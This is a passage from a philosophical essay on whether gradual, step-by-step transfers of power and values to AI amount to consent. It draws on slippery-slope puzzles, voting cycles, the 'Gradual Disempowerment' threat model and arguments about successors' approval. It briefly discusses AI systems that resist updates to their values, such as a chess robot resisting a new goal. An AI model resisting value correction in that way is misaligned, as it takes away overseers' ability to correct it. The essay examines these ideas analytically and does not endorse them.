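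Even if Gandhi reasons well, he should refuse the first pill if he knows that every later Gandhi will be short-sighted, because that pill would then lead all the way to 0. One reader of Alexander's post recommended treating every slope this way, as a single decision in which taking one step means going all the way, and compared it to offering an alcoholic just one drink. That is good advice for a man who can't trust his later selves to look ahead, but it would needlessly cost the foresighted Gandhi $4 million.

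### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists had worked out most of these strategies decades earlier, for people whose only problem was impatience. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes someone who plans how to spread his spending over the coming years and can revise the plan as he goes. He will usually depart from the plan even if everything turns out as he predicted.

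The trouble comes from how people discount the future. Suppose a woman divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. Offered $10 in ten days or $15 in twelve, she values the $10 at 10/11, or about 0.91, and the $15 at 15/13, or about 1.15, so she plans to wait for the $15. On the tenth day, the $10 is worth 10 to her and the $15 only 5, so she takes the $10. If she had discounted by a constant 10% a day, she would have preferred the $15 throughout. Strotz proved that when the discount depends only on how far off a date is, only a constant rate prevents such reversals.

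According to Strotz, people who discount in any other way and don't notice the problem tend to become spendthrifts, always intending to save later. Those who do notice can *precommit*, by removing options from their future selves or attaching penalties to them. Strotz himself had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. People who can't precommit can use *consistent planning*, his term for choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

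The spendthrift is now called *naive*, and the person who anticipates the problem *sophisticated*. Le Yaouanq defines naive people as those who systematically underestimate how often they will depart from their plans, and sophisticated people as those who have a correct model of their future choices. The two can be told apart by how willing they are to commit themselves. The Gandhi who slides to 0 is naive. The man with the fence and the one who reasons backwards are both sophisticated, but only the first can precommit. Strotz held that under certainty people will always prefer precommitment when they can get it, which is consistent with the missing $1 million.

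Philosophers add the *resolute* chooser, a term associated with Edward McClennen. A resolute person carries out a plan because she made it, even if no penalty binds her and she would now prefer something else. A resolute Gandhi would stop at 95 and keep his $5 million without involving his friend. Whether anyone can do this is disputed. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies willpower, explains it through self-prediction. People take what they do now as evidence of what they will do later, so a single lapse can seem to put a whole series of future choices at risk. Alexander describes something similar when he resolves to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes always looks better than stopping, and he stops only because he sees the alternative as playing all night.

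Resolve is harder to rely on when the chooser's values are changing. Strotz's spendthrift wants the same things from one day to the next, and only the date from which he measures his impatience moves, whereas the pill changes what Gandhi wants. In erratio's version, it leaves his other values alone, so 95-Gandhi would be as honest as the original and might well keep his word. If the pills also weakened his respect for promises, his resolve would weaken along with the pacifism it was protecting.

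### Steps that nobody can count

Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble the Gandhi case when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how to change the rules. A gradual succession could easily work this way. A generation that grows up with machine advisers may see less reason than its parents did to keep certain decisions for people, and that generation will decide whether to hand them over. But nobody in a succession would have the information that Gandhi used to calculate where to stop.

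The result depends on where the pills stop working. If they stopped working at 4 instead of 0, the stable points would be 4, 10, 16 and so on up to 100, and Gandhi would refuse the first pill. If they stopped working at 5, he would take five pills and stop at 95. Whether he should take five steps or none therefore depends on where the series ends, which in a succession might be centuries away. The size of the steps matters too. With half-point pills that stop working at 0 and the same five-point tolerance, he would stop at 99.

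There may be no last step to reason backwards from. Another reader of Alexander's post objected that a pill that takes Gandhi from 100 to 99 and then from 99 to 98 removes one percentage point each time, not 1% of his remaining reluctance. If each pill did remove 1% of what remained, his reluctance would shrink like the original traits in Aaronson's 1% example and never reach zero.

An endless series would not force Gandhi to slide, though. Suppose the scale goes down forever in equal steps. If everyone expects Gandhis at 95, 89, 83 and so on to refuse, then 95-Gandhi has a good reason to refuse, because one more pill would lead him to 89, which is further than he is willing to go. The same reasoning works if everyone expects refusals at 96, 90, 84 and so on. Each pattern of expectations is self-fulfilling, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one rather than another. A conspicuous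 stopping point could determine which pattern people expect, even without penalties, which is close to Schelling's original idea.

It is also unclear what the scale would measure. Gandhi has one number to watch, but Yudkowsky and colleagues describe human values as extremely complicated and say that people can't see this complexity by looking inward. If they are right, a generation that resolved to keep 95% of its values could not say which 5% it was willing to lose, and its grandchildren would have trouble telling whether they had passed the limit.

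### Binding someone else

Gandhi's oath binds the same man who swore it and keeps the $5 million. Over many generations, the people who make a binding rule are different from those who must live under it. Strotz describes a similar case, in which the eldest of several brothers decides how to divide a year's income from an estate, then dies and is succeeded by the next. The brother in charge could set up an irrevocable trust, or give his favourites extra while he still can. Strotz used the brothers to cast doubt on whether even a single person's wishes over time add up to one will. He called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and asked, when someone sets up a trust and later wants to revoke it, which date's wishes should prevail.

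With one person, there is some case for letting the earlier self decide, since the later self inherits both the agreement and what was gained from it. But an earlier generation could take the benefits of the first five steps, forbid the sixth, and leave its descendants with the burden of stopping. Those descendants might reasonably ask why the limit falls just after the steps their ancestors wanted to take.

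Gandhi's friend is also reliable because he takes no pills, so his values stay the same. In a succession, the judges and trustees who enforce the limit would be part of the changing society, so their values could change too.

The generations in between would also have more influence than 95-Gandhi. He can only accept or refuse a pill that someone else designed, whereas they would educate or build their successors. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) finds a similar problem in AI systems that are meant to learn their values as they operate. Such a system's existing values affect how it works, which gives it many opportunities to influence what it learns next. Armstrong expects most values to resist further updating. If that is also true of people, each generation will resist changes that it recognises as changes in its values, and this would slow the slide. But it would not slow changes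 that people are willing to tolerate, as every Gandhi is, or that they don't notice.

### The cost of refusing the first pill

Refusing every change in values, beginning with the first, has a downside even for Gandhi. He would give up at least $4 million that he could have taken without risk, and if the money would have saved lives, his refusal would lead to deaths, which his pacifism is meant to prevent.

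A more serious objection is that the puzzle uses a change everyone knows to be bad, when the arithmetic would be the same for a good one. Suppose a slaveholder in 1800 is as attached to slavery as Gandhi is to peace, and can tolerate successors up to five points less attached to it than he is. If he is short-sighted, his line of successors will eventually reach abolition. With a fence, their support for slavery would stay at 95%, and if they all reasoned backwards it would stay at 96%. The foresight that saves Gandhi from becoming a murderer would therefore have prevented one of the best moral changes in history.

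Yudkowsky and colleagues use the same period to warn against fixing values permanently. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring slavery back. They conclude that fixed values are clearly undesirable, but that most random changes would be even worse. They suggest aiming for what people would want if they knew more, could consider more arguments, and could reflect on themselves and change. This amounts to a standard of reflective endorsement. It gives Gandhi a reason to refuse the murder pill, which would change him without teaching him anything, and it leaves the slaveholder open to the case for abolition. But the standard is hard to apply, since people disagree about what they would want if they were wiser.

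The problem also arises within a single life. Erratio compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and terrible. Charlie would refuse a cure with no side effects because he doesn't want his future self to believe, falsely in his view, that everything is fine. He reasons just as Gandhi does, yet most people would want him to take the cure. A commenter named Alicorn pointed out that Charlie might still be persuaded if he cares about something else, such as a family that his depression is hurting. A person's values rarely all oppose a given change, and the ones that favour it can be a legitimate reason to accept it.

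Refusing all change may be impossible. Children argue with their parents, and people learn things that alter what they care about. To prevent this, a society would have to restrict teaching and discussion, and would lose some of its present values by doing so. Strotz thought that people precommit less often than one might expect because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep their options open. That uncertainty is far greater over centuries than over one person's working life, so a permanent limit on change has a high risk of being set in the wrong place. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a chess robot that resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot is right to resist by its own standard, but it seems a poor model for how humanity should treat its own values.

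## Does agreeing to each step amount to agreeing to the whole?

Gandhi decides only for himself, and he knows what the pill does. In a succession, billions of people would face changes that someone else had designed. Their agreement could fall short of valid consent even if each of them had consistent preferences that never changed, so the answer also depends on what makes consent valid.

In medicine, a patient's agreement to an operation authorises the surgeon only if the patient understands what it involves, has a real alternative and is free from pressure. The patient must also have standing, meaning that the decision is hers to make. She cannot, for example, agree to surgery on her neighbour.

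A gradual transition gives people fairly good information about the next step, which resembles things they have already seen, but much worse information about where the steps lead. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that handing the economy over to machines would probably look very good for the average person at first, as almost everything became cheaper and better. The frightening phase would come later, perhaps after a long pause, when the machine economy had grown so large that it competed with people for land or power. If he is right, people's experience of the early steps would mislead them about the late ones.

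Real alternatives can exist at the start and then disappear. The first people to refuse a smartphone gave up very little, but someone who refuses one now may have trouble using a bank.

Pressure is harder to judge. A threat invalidates consent, but hardship often does not. A man with cancer may feel he has no choice about surgery, but his consent is still valid. Similarly, a firm that automates because its rivals have done so is still making its own decision. But consenting to surgery doesn't mean the man agreed to have cancer, and buying the software doesn't mean the firm agreed to the race that made the purchase necessary.

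The hardest problem is deciding who has standing to agree. A company has the right to replace its own accountants, but if thousands of companies do this, they change the labour market and the tax base for people who had no part in the decision. We usually accept such side effects, and nobody needs the whole town's permission to open a shop. Accepting them seems less reasonable if together they would end most people's influence over the future. The people affected would also include those not yet born, who cannot be asked.

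### A step and the path it opens

Consent covers only what someone has agreed to. A woman who boards a non-stop train from London to Edinburgh has agreed to go to Edinburgh. If she boards a stopping train, she has agreed to go as far as the next station, where she can get off. If the guard keeps the doors locked all the way to Edinburgh, she can fairly complain, even though she boarded willingly.

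Agreeing to a single step is enough if people can still refuse the next one, because each further step then requires fresh consent. If they can't refuse, agreeing to the step commits them to the whole path, and they have to know this when they agree. For example, a company that lets a machine draft its contracts can reverse that decision a month later, but this becomes hard to do once it has dismissed everyone who knew how to draft them.

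Hanson's *Small Change Good, Big Change Bad* (Overcoming Bias) describes what he calls the standard debate about change, with examples including immigration and falling fertility. Some people look at small changes and like them, or don't mind them enough to do what it would take to reverse them. Others imagine the trend continuing until the result is very large and disturbing. Neither habit is reliable. Many trends stop by themselves, and someone who judged every step by extrapolating it would refuse nearly everything. But people who agree to a step because they intend to go no further should check that they will be able to stop.

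### Three votes

When a majority is enough to approve a step, agreement can go wrong even among well-informed people who could refuse. Suppose A is the present arrangement, and B, C and D are successive stages in handing decisions to machines. Three voters rank them as follows, and their rankings never change:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | D | C | B |
| Voter 2 | B | A | D | C |
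| Voter 3 | C | B | A | D |

In the first vote, voters 2 and 3 choose B over A. Voters 1 and 3 then choose C over B, and voters 1 and 2 choose D over C. A majority supports each step, and each voter is on the winning side twice. Yet all three prefer A to D, so none of them supports the change as a whole.

The proof about transitive preferences doesn't apply, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's are transitive. Voter 1 also opposed the first step, voter 2 the second and voter 3 the third, so no step had everyone's consent. Requiring unanimity would have kept them at A, but it would also let any one person block any change.

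Foresight helps here, as it helped Gandhi. Suppose that a refusal ends the series and that the voters know one another's rankings. They can see that a majority at C would go on to D, so the choice between B and C is in effect a choice between B and D. Voters 2 and 3 prefer B to D, so the series stops at B, which a majority prefers to A. Even voters who lacked this foresight and reached D could vote unanimously to return to A, if A was still possible and somebody put it on the ballot.

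Whoever decides which questions people vote on, and in what order, can therefore have a lot of power. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, studied votes on options that differ in more than one respect, such as how much machines decide and who gets the profits. He proved that, under fairly weak assumptions about what voters want, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. He concluded that someone designing the agenda could generally reach virtually any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

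This doesn't mean that majorities tend to drift towards extremes. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that a series of votes is much easier to move towards the centre of the voters' opinions than away from it, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. So if preferences stayed fixed, voting alone would be unlikely to lead humanity by accident to a future that nearly everyone hates. The danger is greater if someone deliberately chooses the order of the questions, or if the centre moves because people's values change.

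### The railway to Ithaca

Most steps in a gradual transition would never come to a vote, because people would take them by buying things. "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 article by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes how this can go wrong. His example was the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

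Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip, but the railway added up these decisions to decide whether to keep the service. No single trip made a noticeable difference to the line's survival, so nobody had a reason to consider the line's survival when choosing how to travel. Yet every trip by car made it slightly less likely that there would be a train in the next snowstorm. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn wrote that when the market combines the separate choices of a hundred consumers into one large outcome, they might not have voted for that outcome if asked.

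Kahn proposed asking everyone in the area how much they would pledge each year to keep the trains available, and comparing this with what they actually spend on tickets. Suppose the line loses $100,000 a year and 5,000 residents would each pledge $30 on top of their fares. They value the service at $150,000 more than they pay for it, so closing it would be a mistake, even though this extra value doesn't appear in the railway's accounts. If they would pledge only $10 each, or $50,000 in total, closure would be justified even if it saddened them.

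Kahn believed that people would have pledged enough to keep the line open, but his only evidence was his own introspection, and expressing dismay costs nothing. The case illustrates well how small choices can produce an outcome that nobody chose, but it is less convincing as proof that closing the line was wrong.

The ecologist William Odum later applied the idea to coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. People converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, one decision at a time, without anyone planning the overall loss. The public might well have voted to keep the marshes if asked.

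Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* imagines an alien offering humanity the car 75 years ago. Each of us would have the power of 200 horses and could travel at 60 to 80 miles an hour, but cars would kill 40,000 people a year and bring global warming, suburban sprawl and endless commuting. According to the article, if there is a chance that we would have refused this offer, we have cars because of the tyranny of small decisions. This test is too weak, since there is some chance that people would refuse almost anything. The offer also leaves out ambulances and much else.

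Living Economics has a better argument about what happened to the alternatives. As people drove and flew more, the railways lost money and found it harder to attract capital and good managers. Service got worse, which made driving more sensible. Even when the roads became congested, people might still have preferred cars as long as train service got worse faster than traffic did. Every driver chose freely between the options available, but those options depended on what earlier travellers had chosen.

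Something similar could happen to work that people now do for one another. If most families use a machine tutor for most lessons, fewer people will train as teachers, and parents who want a human teacher for a struggling child may not find one. They will then agree to the machine tutor and may even be grateful for it. Parents a generation earlier also agreed to each machine lesson, but no one in either generation agreed to lose human teachers altogether.

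### Drifting

A person can also reach an important outcome without having decided on it. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory applies only to ordinary, medium-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for medium-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. In *Opting*, a summary from 1984–85, she had already described large decisions as ones that transform the person who makes them.

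She distinguished three ways this can happen: *opting*, *converting* and *drifting*. People who opt make a transforming decision knowing that it is one. People who drift make a life-changing decision through a series of incremental ones. A woman might take a job abroad for a year and renew her contract every spring. After twenty years she has emigrated, though she never compared spending her life abroad with spending it at home.

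Drifting isn't always worse than opting. Someone who opts has to choose a life she hasn't tried, and living it may change the standards by which she judges it. The drifter at least knows what the past year was like, which is the kind of knowledge defenders of gradual change value. The emigrant can still go home at fifty, but by then her parents may have died and her friends may have moved away, so the life she could have returned to at thirty may no longer be available. When a whole society drifts, there is also no one person responsible for noticing the drift.

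Ullmann-Margalit's comparison with physics is also a problem for critics of gradual change. If decision theory doesn't work for very large decisions, humanity can't avoid drifting simply by weighing the benefits and harms of each entire path and choosing the best one.

### How each handover could make sense

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without any machine rebelling.

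"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that it matters more that the systems can't function without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so firms have to make what people want and pay people to make it. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Beliefs that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out with them.

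AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its machines decide. Workers stop learning skills that will soon be worthless, which makes employers even more dependent on AI. Machines can offer a lonely person more patience and affection than most acquaintances will. Once enough conversation passes through AI, anyone who avoids it gets left out, and people may need AI's help to reach some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Governments fear falling behind one another, and they find that machine administrators work around the clock and don't take bribes.

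Each handover makes sense to those who make it, but it leaves the system a little less dependent on people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If the government distributes the profits of AI to everyone, people will depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Meanwhile, companies can use their new wealth to persuade voters and legislators to allow more automation.

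The paper distinguishes two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get basic necessities because machines outcompete them for land, energy and materials. According to the paper, the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

A small example, not taken from their paper, shows how this affects consent. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 3 a year while humans run both governments. If one hands its government over to machines, its benefit rises to 4 and the other's falls to 1. If the second country then does the same, both get 2. Each country gains from its own handover when it makes it, but both end up worse off than they began. Each fully agreed to its own handover, but the second never agreed to the first country's, which was the step that harmed it.

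Voters may be in the same position as the second country. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects politicians to campaign on keeping humans in charge and then find that competition leaves them no practical way to do it. People could vote against the change at every election and get it anyway. He pointed out that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because culture forms the preferences by which people judge it. The loss might never feel like a loss, so boycotts, public consultations and elections would not be enough to prevent it. This is a serious problem for any argument from consent, but the paper overstates it by claiming that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment but not cultural disempowerment. Parents, for example, notice and complain about what new media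 are doing to their children. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, gives a more ordinary reason why a society might miss the change, which is that governments attend to visible crises while slow losses continue.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at individual conversations with AI. It treats deferring to an AI as disempowering not in itself, but if it leads to, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically the person's own. This matters for consent because people may well ask an AI whether to accept the next step. The paper also predicts that people will face competition first from human colleagues who work with AI, and only later from AI agents working alone. The early steps would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition for jobs.

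### Would people resist?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out society's reactions. He thinks they treat technology as the driving force and describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, movements and conflicts would probably redirect or reverse the process. The expectation of very advanced AI might itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrived, as a rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that ruins it.

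*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, though Jedlička is right that it mostly fails there. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. They propose remedies, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Nobody yet knows how effective opposition would be. Effective opposition might make the transition less smooth but give it a better claim to consent, because people would have shown that they could refuse.

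Wiblin also objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who would then be richer and in a sense more powerful than before. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings once held absolute power but became figureheads. He admitted that he couldn't conclusively explain why humans wouldn't keep a small income forever, and said only that they would be very vulnerable. Someone more optimistic could point to retired people, who no longer work but live safely on their savings because the law protects their property.

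The example of the aristocrats can also support the other side, since most of us are glad they lost their power. But we approve of their decline because everyone else gained, not because they agreed to it. A similar defence of human disempowerment would have to appeal to what the machines gain, assuming they have interests at all. That is close to Shiller's argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

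Handing over a task also doesn't always mean losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly, as airline passengers can choose their destination without being able to fly the plane. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. Under its definition, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

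It is useful to ask whether each step can be reversed. A country that lets machines run its tax office has given up little if it could take the office back. But it can also lose that ability gradually. The law might still allow ministers to take over the office long after everyone who understood how it worked has retired.

### Must succession be voluntary?

Richard Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. At the end of Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain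 resources and power over time.

Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession, and says we can choose whether to regard the new beings as our offspring. He also says that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and calls this very important. He said this while discussing with Patel which principles to teach children. He didn't explain who would have to agree, or whether they would agree to each step or to the outcome.

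A change can be both inevitable and voluntary. John Locke described a man who is happy to stay in a room and doesn't know that somebody has locked the door. He stays willingly, but he couldn't have left. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, people's willingness might still influence when it happens and what kind of beings take over, but not whether it happens.

Sutton's first reason is that nobody can act for humanity as a whole to stop succession. If so, nobody can agree to succession on humanity's behalf either. Sutton suggests that people should mostly pursue their own local goals, because it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants. But the travellers in Ithaca lost their railway by pursuing their local goals. Patel accepted that succession is coming, but he wanted to know what kind of change it would be. He said that someone in Russia in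 the 1900s might have been fed up with the tsar and still have wanted to know what would come next before agreeing to it.

Sutton also observes that most people now have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands humanity's consent to the whole path, since nobody gave such consent to industrialisation. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, even people with little formal say have had some protection, because their rulers needed them to work and fight. They would lose this protection in a transition to machine labour and machine armies.

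Whether voluntary steps are enough therefore depends on who has to agree to them. If only those who take a step must agree, everyone can end up worse off, as the two countries did. If everyone affected must agree, a single objector can block a change that would help billions. A compromise would be to let those who object live apart, as the Amish do. Duvenaud described to Wiblin how this might end, using the example of a family that has opted out of the economy and lives in luxury on an acre of land. The government, or those still in the economy, come to see this as criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. The family could keep living apart only as long as those who had accepted the change allowed it.

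## Does it count that those who come later will approve?

The beings at the end of a transition can't consent to it, because they don't exist until it is over, but they can look back and approve. They would also know what their kind of life is like, which we don't. An upload could tell us whether uploads get lonely, whereas we can only guess.

Hardly anyone today wishes that an earlier generation had made its customs permanent, though many generations would have liked to. Our dislike of a strange future may deserve no more weight than our ancestors' dislike of the way we live now.

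Hanson has argued along these lines for years. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by emulated human brains, which he calls ems. A critical review on Econlib (2016) quotes his remark that if we understood how different our ancestors were, we would expect our descendants "to seem quite strange". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias), he says most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. So if those changes were improvements, we owe them partly to people's ignorance. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) attributes the fear of AI to an instinct about powerful strangers, which he thinks we are wrongly applying to our own descendants.

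In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson has also suggested that people might adapt to most strange futures and come to approve of them, given enough time. Hanson's own words on the subject are about identity. In *Future Generations*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that when you look back, "you're much more willing to embrace the path that led to you" than when you look forward to where you might go.

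Hanson's example is the transporter from *Star Trek*, which scans a traveller's atoms, sends the information to a planet, puts new atoms in the same arrangement there and throws the old ones away. According to Hanson, only about half of people expect the person who steps out to be them, but if you tell them they have just stepped out, all of them say that the person who went in was them. Callard asked whether his strategy was to persuade doubters by letting them watch one traveller after another say no beforehand and yes afterwards, and Hanson said it was.

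Callard thought the difference made sense because we know much more when we look back. We often do, but not in this case. The traveller who steps out has all the memories of the one who stepped in, and would say yes whether the original had survived or had died and been replaced by a copy. A doubter could not learn which had happened even from a thousand such answers. The approval of people at the end of a transition might be uninformative in the same way.

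### The teenager who wants a child

Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, studied a more ordinary version of the problem. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, and realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day. That seemed a good reason to work. But in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a child. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier later, and that having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and be glad he exists. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though she is right about all of this.

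Harman does not think the young mother's love would distort her judgement. Harman finds it entirely reasonable for the mother to prefer the world that contains her child, even if she admits that things would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child.

Another explanation is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad that she didn't become a mother at fourteen. The reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, since it supports both choices, but Harman doesn't think this shows where. When we expect to be happy with either option, we usually conclude that both are reasonable, but having a child at fourteen isn't reasonable.

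Asking which choice would make the girl *more* glad wouldn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would be more intensely glad to have had the child than to have refrained, because people feel more strongly about someone they love than about having been prudent.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge what is valuable. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. They aim at the truth, which stays the same, so we can treat a better-informed later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. The mother's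 preference rests on her love for a particular child. The girl has no such child yet, so she can't use that love as a reason to have one.

Harman also considers a woman deciding whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. The woman doesn't mind being what others call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. Army life would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value these changes. Harman argues that this later approval isn't a good reason to join. The case is closer to succession than the teenager's, because army life would change the standards she will judge it by.

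If Harman is right, we can grant that our successors' gladness would be reasonable, since a generation of uploads would love one another and feel at home in their world. But we still couldn't infer from their gladness whether to create them. Her argument also doesn't show that we shouldn't. The girl has good independent reasons to wait, but people disagree about whether there are any such reasons against succession.

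Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. If they don't, they will love the adult whom deafness has helped to shape and be glad they left him as he was. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because she thinks being deaf is worse than hearing. Many deaf people reject that judgement, but her criticism of the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on it. The prediction that they will be glad relies only on deafness shaping a person's character, so it would be just as accurate if deafness were far worse than it is, or no disadvantage at all.

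### What we can't regret

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace develops the young mother's case in *The View from Here* (2013). He defines regretting something on balance as wishing, all things considered, that it had not happened. He argues that because the mother is unconditionally glad her child exists, she can't regret in this sense anything the child's existence depended on, including her decision at fourteen. She may still think it was a bad decision. Bernard Williams had suggested that a painter like Gauguin, who left his family for his art, might be justified in hindsight if the paintings turned out well. On Wallace's view, success could make the painter unable to regret leaving without making it any more justified.

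Wallace then applies the idea to whole lives. Many comfortable people have careers and pleasures that depend on unjust social arrangements. He argues that by being glad of their lives, they commit themselves to being glad of things that don't deserve it.

Beings at the end of a succession would owe their existence to all the steps that led to them, including any that involved fraud or force. On Wallace's view, if they were unconditionally glad to exist, they couldn't wish those steps undone. Their lack of regret therefore wouldn't be evidence that the path had been fair.

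One can resist Wallace here. A man may love his daughter and still wish that the war that sent him to a refugee camp, where he met her mother, had never happened. He might say that he can't imagine life without the girl, but that no one person's existence is worth so many deaths. If our successors could think like this, we would learn more from their approval, since they could withhold it. But they would need to care about what happened to those who came before them.

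### Glad to have one's own values

Creatures tend to be attached to their values as well as to their children. In a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, responds to Hanson's reminder that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that basically everyone who comes into existence with some set of values is glad that the process didn't produce somebody with different ones. If by some horrible mistake we started a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered, because otherwise there would have been less suffering.

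This is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation applied to the past, and it means that those who come later would approve equally whether the transition led to something wonderful or something hideous.

A defender of the final standpoint could object that the suffering has to happen to someone, and that the victims wouldn't approve. This future would fail the test if approval had to be unanimous, but a world in which every being cared only about making paperclips could pass it. Even without victims, it is unclear whose approval should count. The Econlib reviewer complains that Hanson treats the ems as his descendants, whereas the reviewer counts the biological humans who would still be living alongside them. Ems can be copied, so they could easily outvote everyone else.

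Some of what our successors might say would be informative despite Carlsmith's objection. People can be attached to their values and still find their lives miserable, and some wish they had never been born. So if the beings at the end reported that they were rarely in pain and seldom lonely, we would learn something, provided that they could feel and that nobody had trained them to say it. They would have real authority on what their lives were like, but much less on whether it was good that such lives had replaced ours.

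People who choose different successors don't wrong the ones who might have existed instead, though our relief that nobody prevented our own existence might also suggest that they do. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

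### Sour grapes

People who live through part of the transition adapt to it, so their approval can mislead in a different way from that of beings the transition brought into existence. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster wrote the classic account of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His preference is *adaptive*, meaning he formed it by adjusting to the options he has. If we took it at face value, we would conclude that he loses nothing by going without grapes.

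Elster contrasts this with what he calls character planning, in which someone deliberately reshapes her desires to fit her circumstances. A woman who is losing her sight might set out to learn to love music. She knows what she is doing and why, while the fox changes his mind without noticing. Character planning also tends to make people enjoy what they can have more, rather than think less of what they can't have, as the fox does.

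Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience that he prefers the city will still prefer it if he moves back to the country. If his preference reverses each time he moves, he was only getting used to wherever he lived. This suggests testing a gradual transition by bringing back the old option and seeing what people choose. The parents who were grateful for a machine tutor when human teachers had become scarce could try a good human teacher for a year. If they then went back to the machine, their preference for it would deserve respect. But nobody can run this test once there are no human teachers left, so approval is hardest to check for the changes that are hardest to undo.

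The philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to criticise measuring welfare by satisfaction. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme told them more about it, so a survey of their satisfaction might have shown little wrong. Nussbaum would instead ask what people are able to do and be, and her list of central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason and friendship with others.

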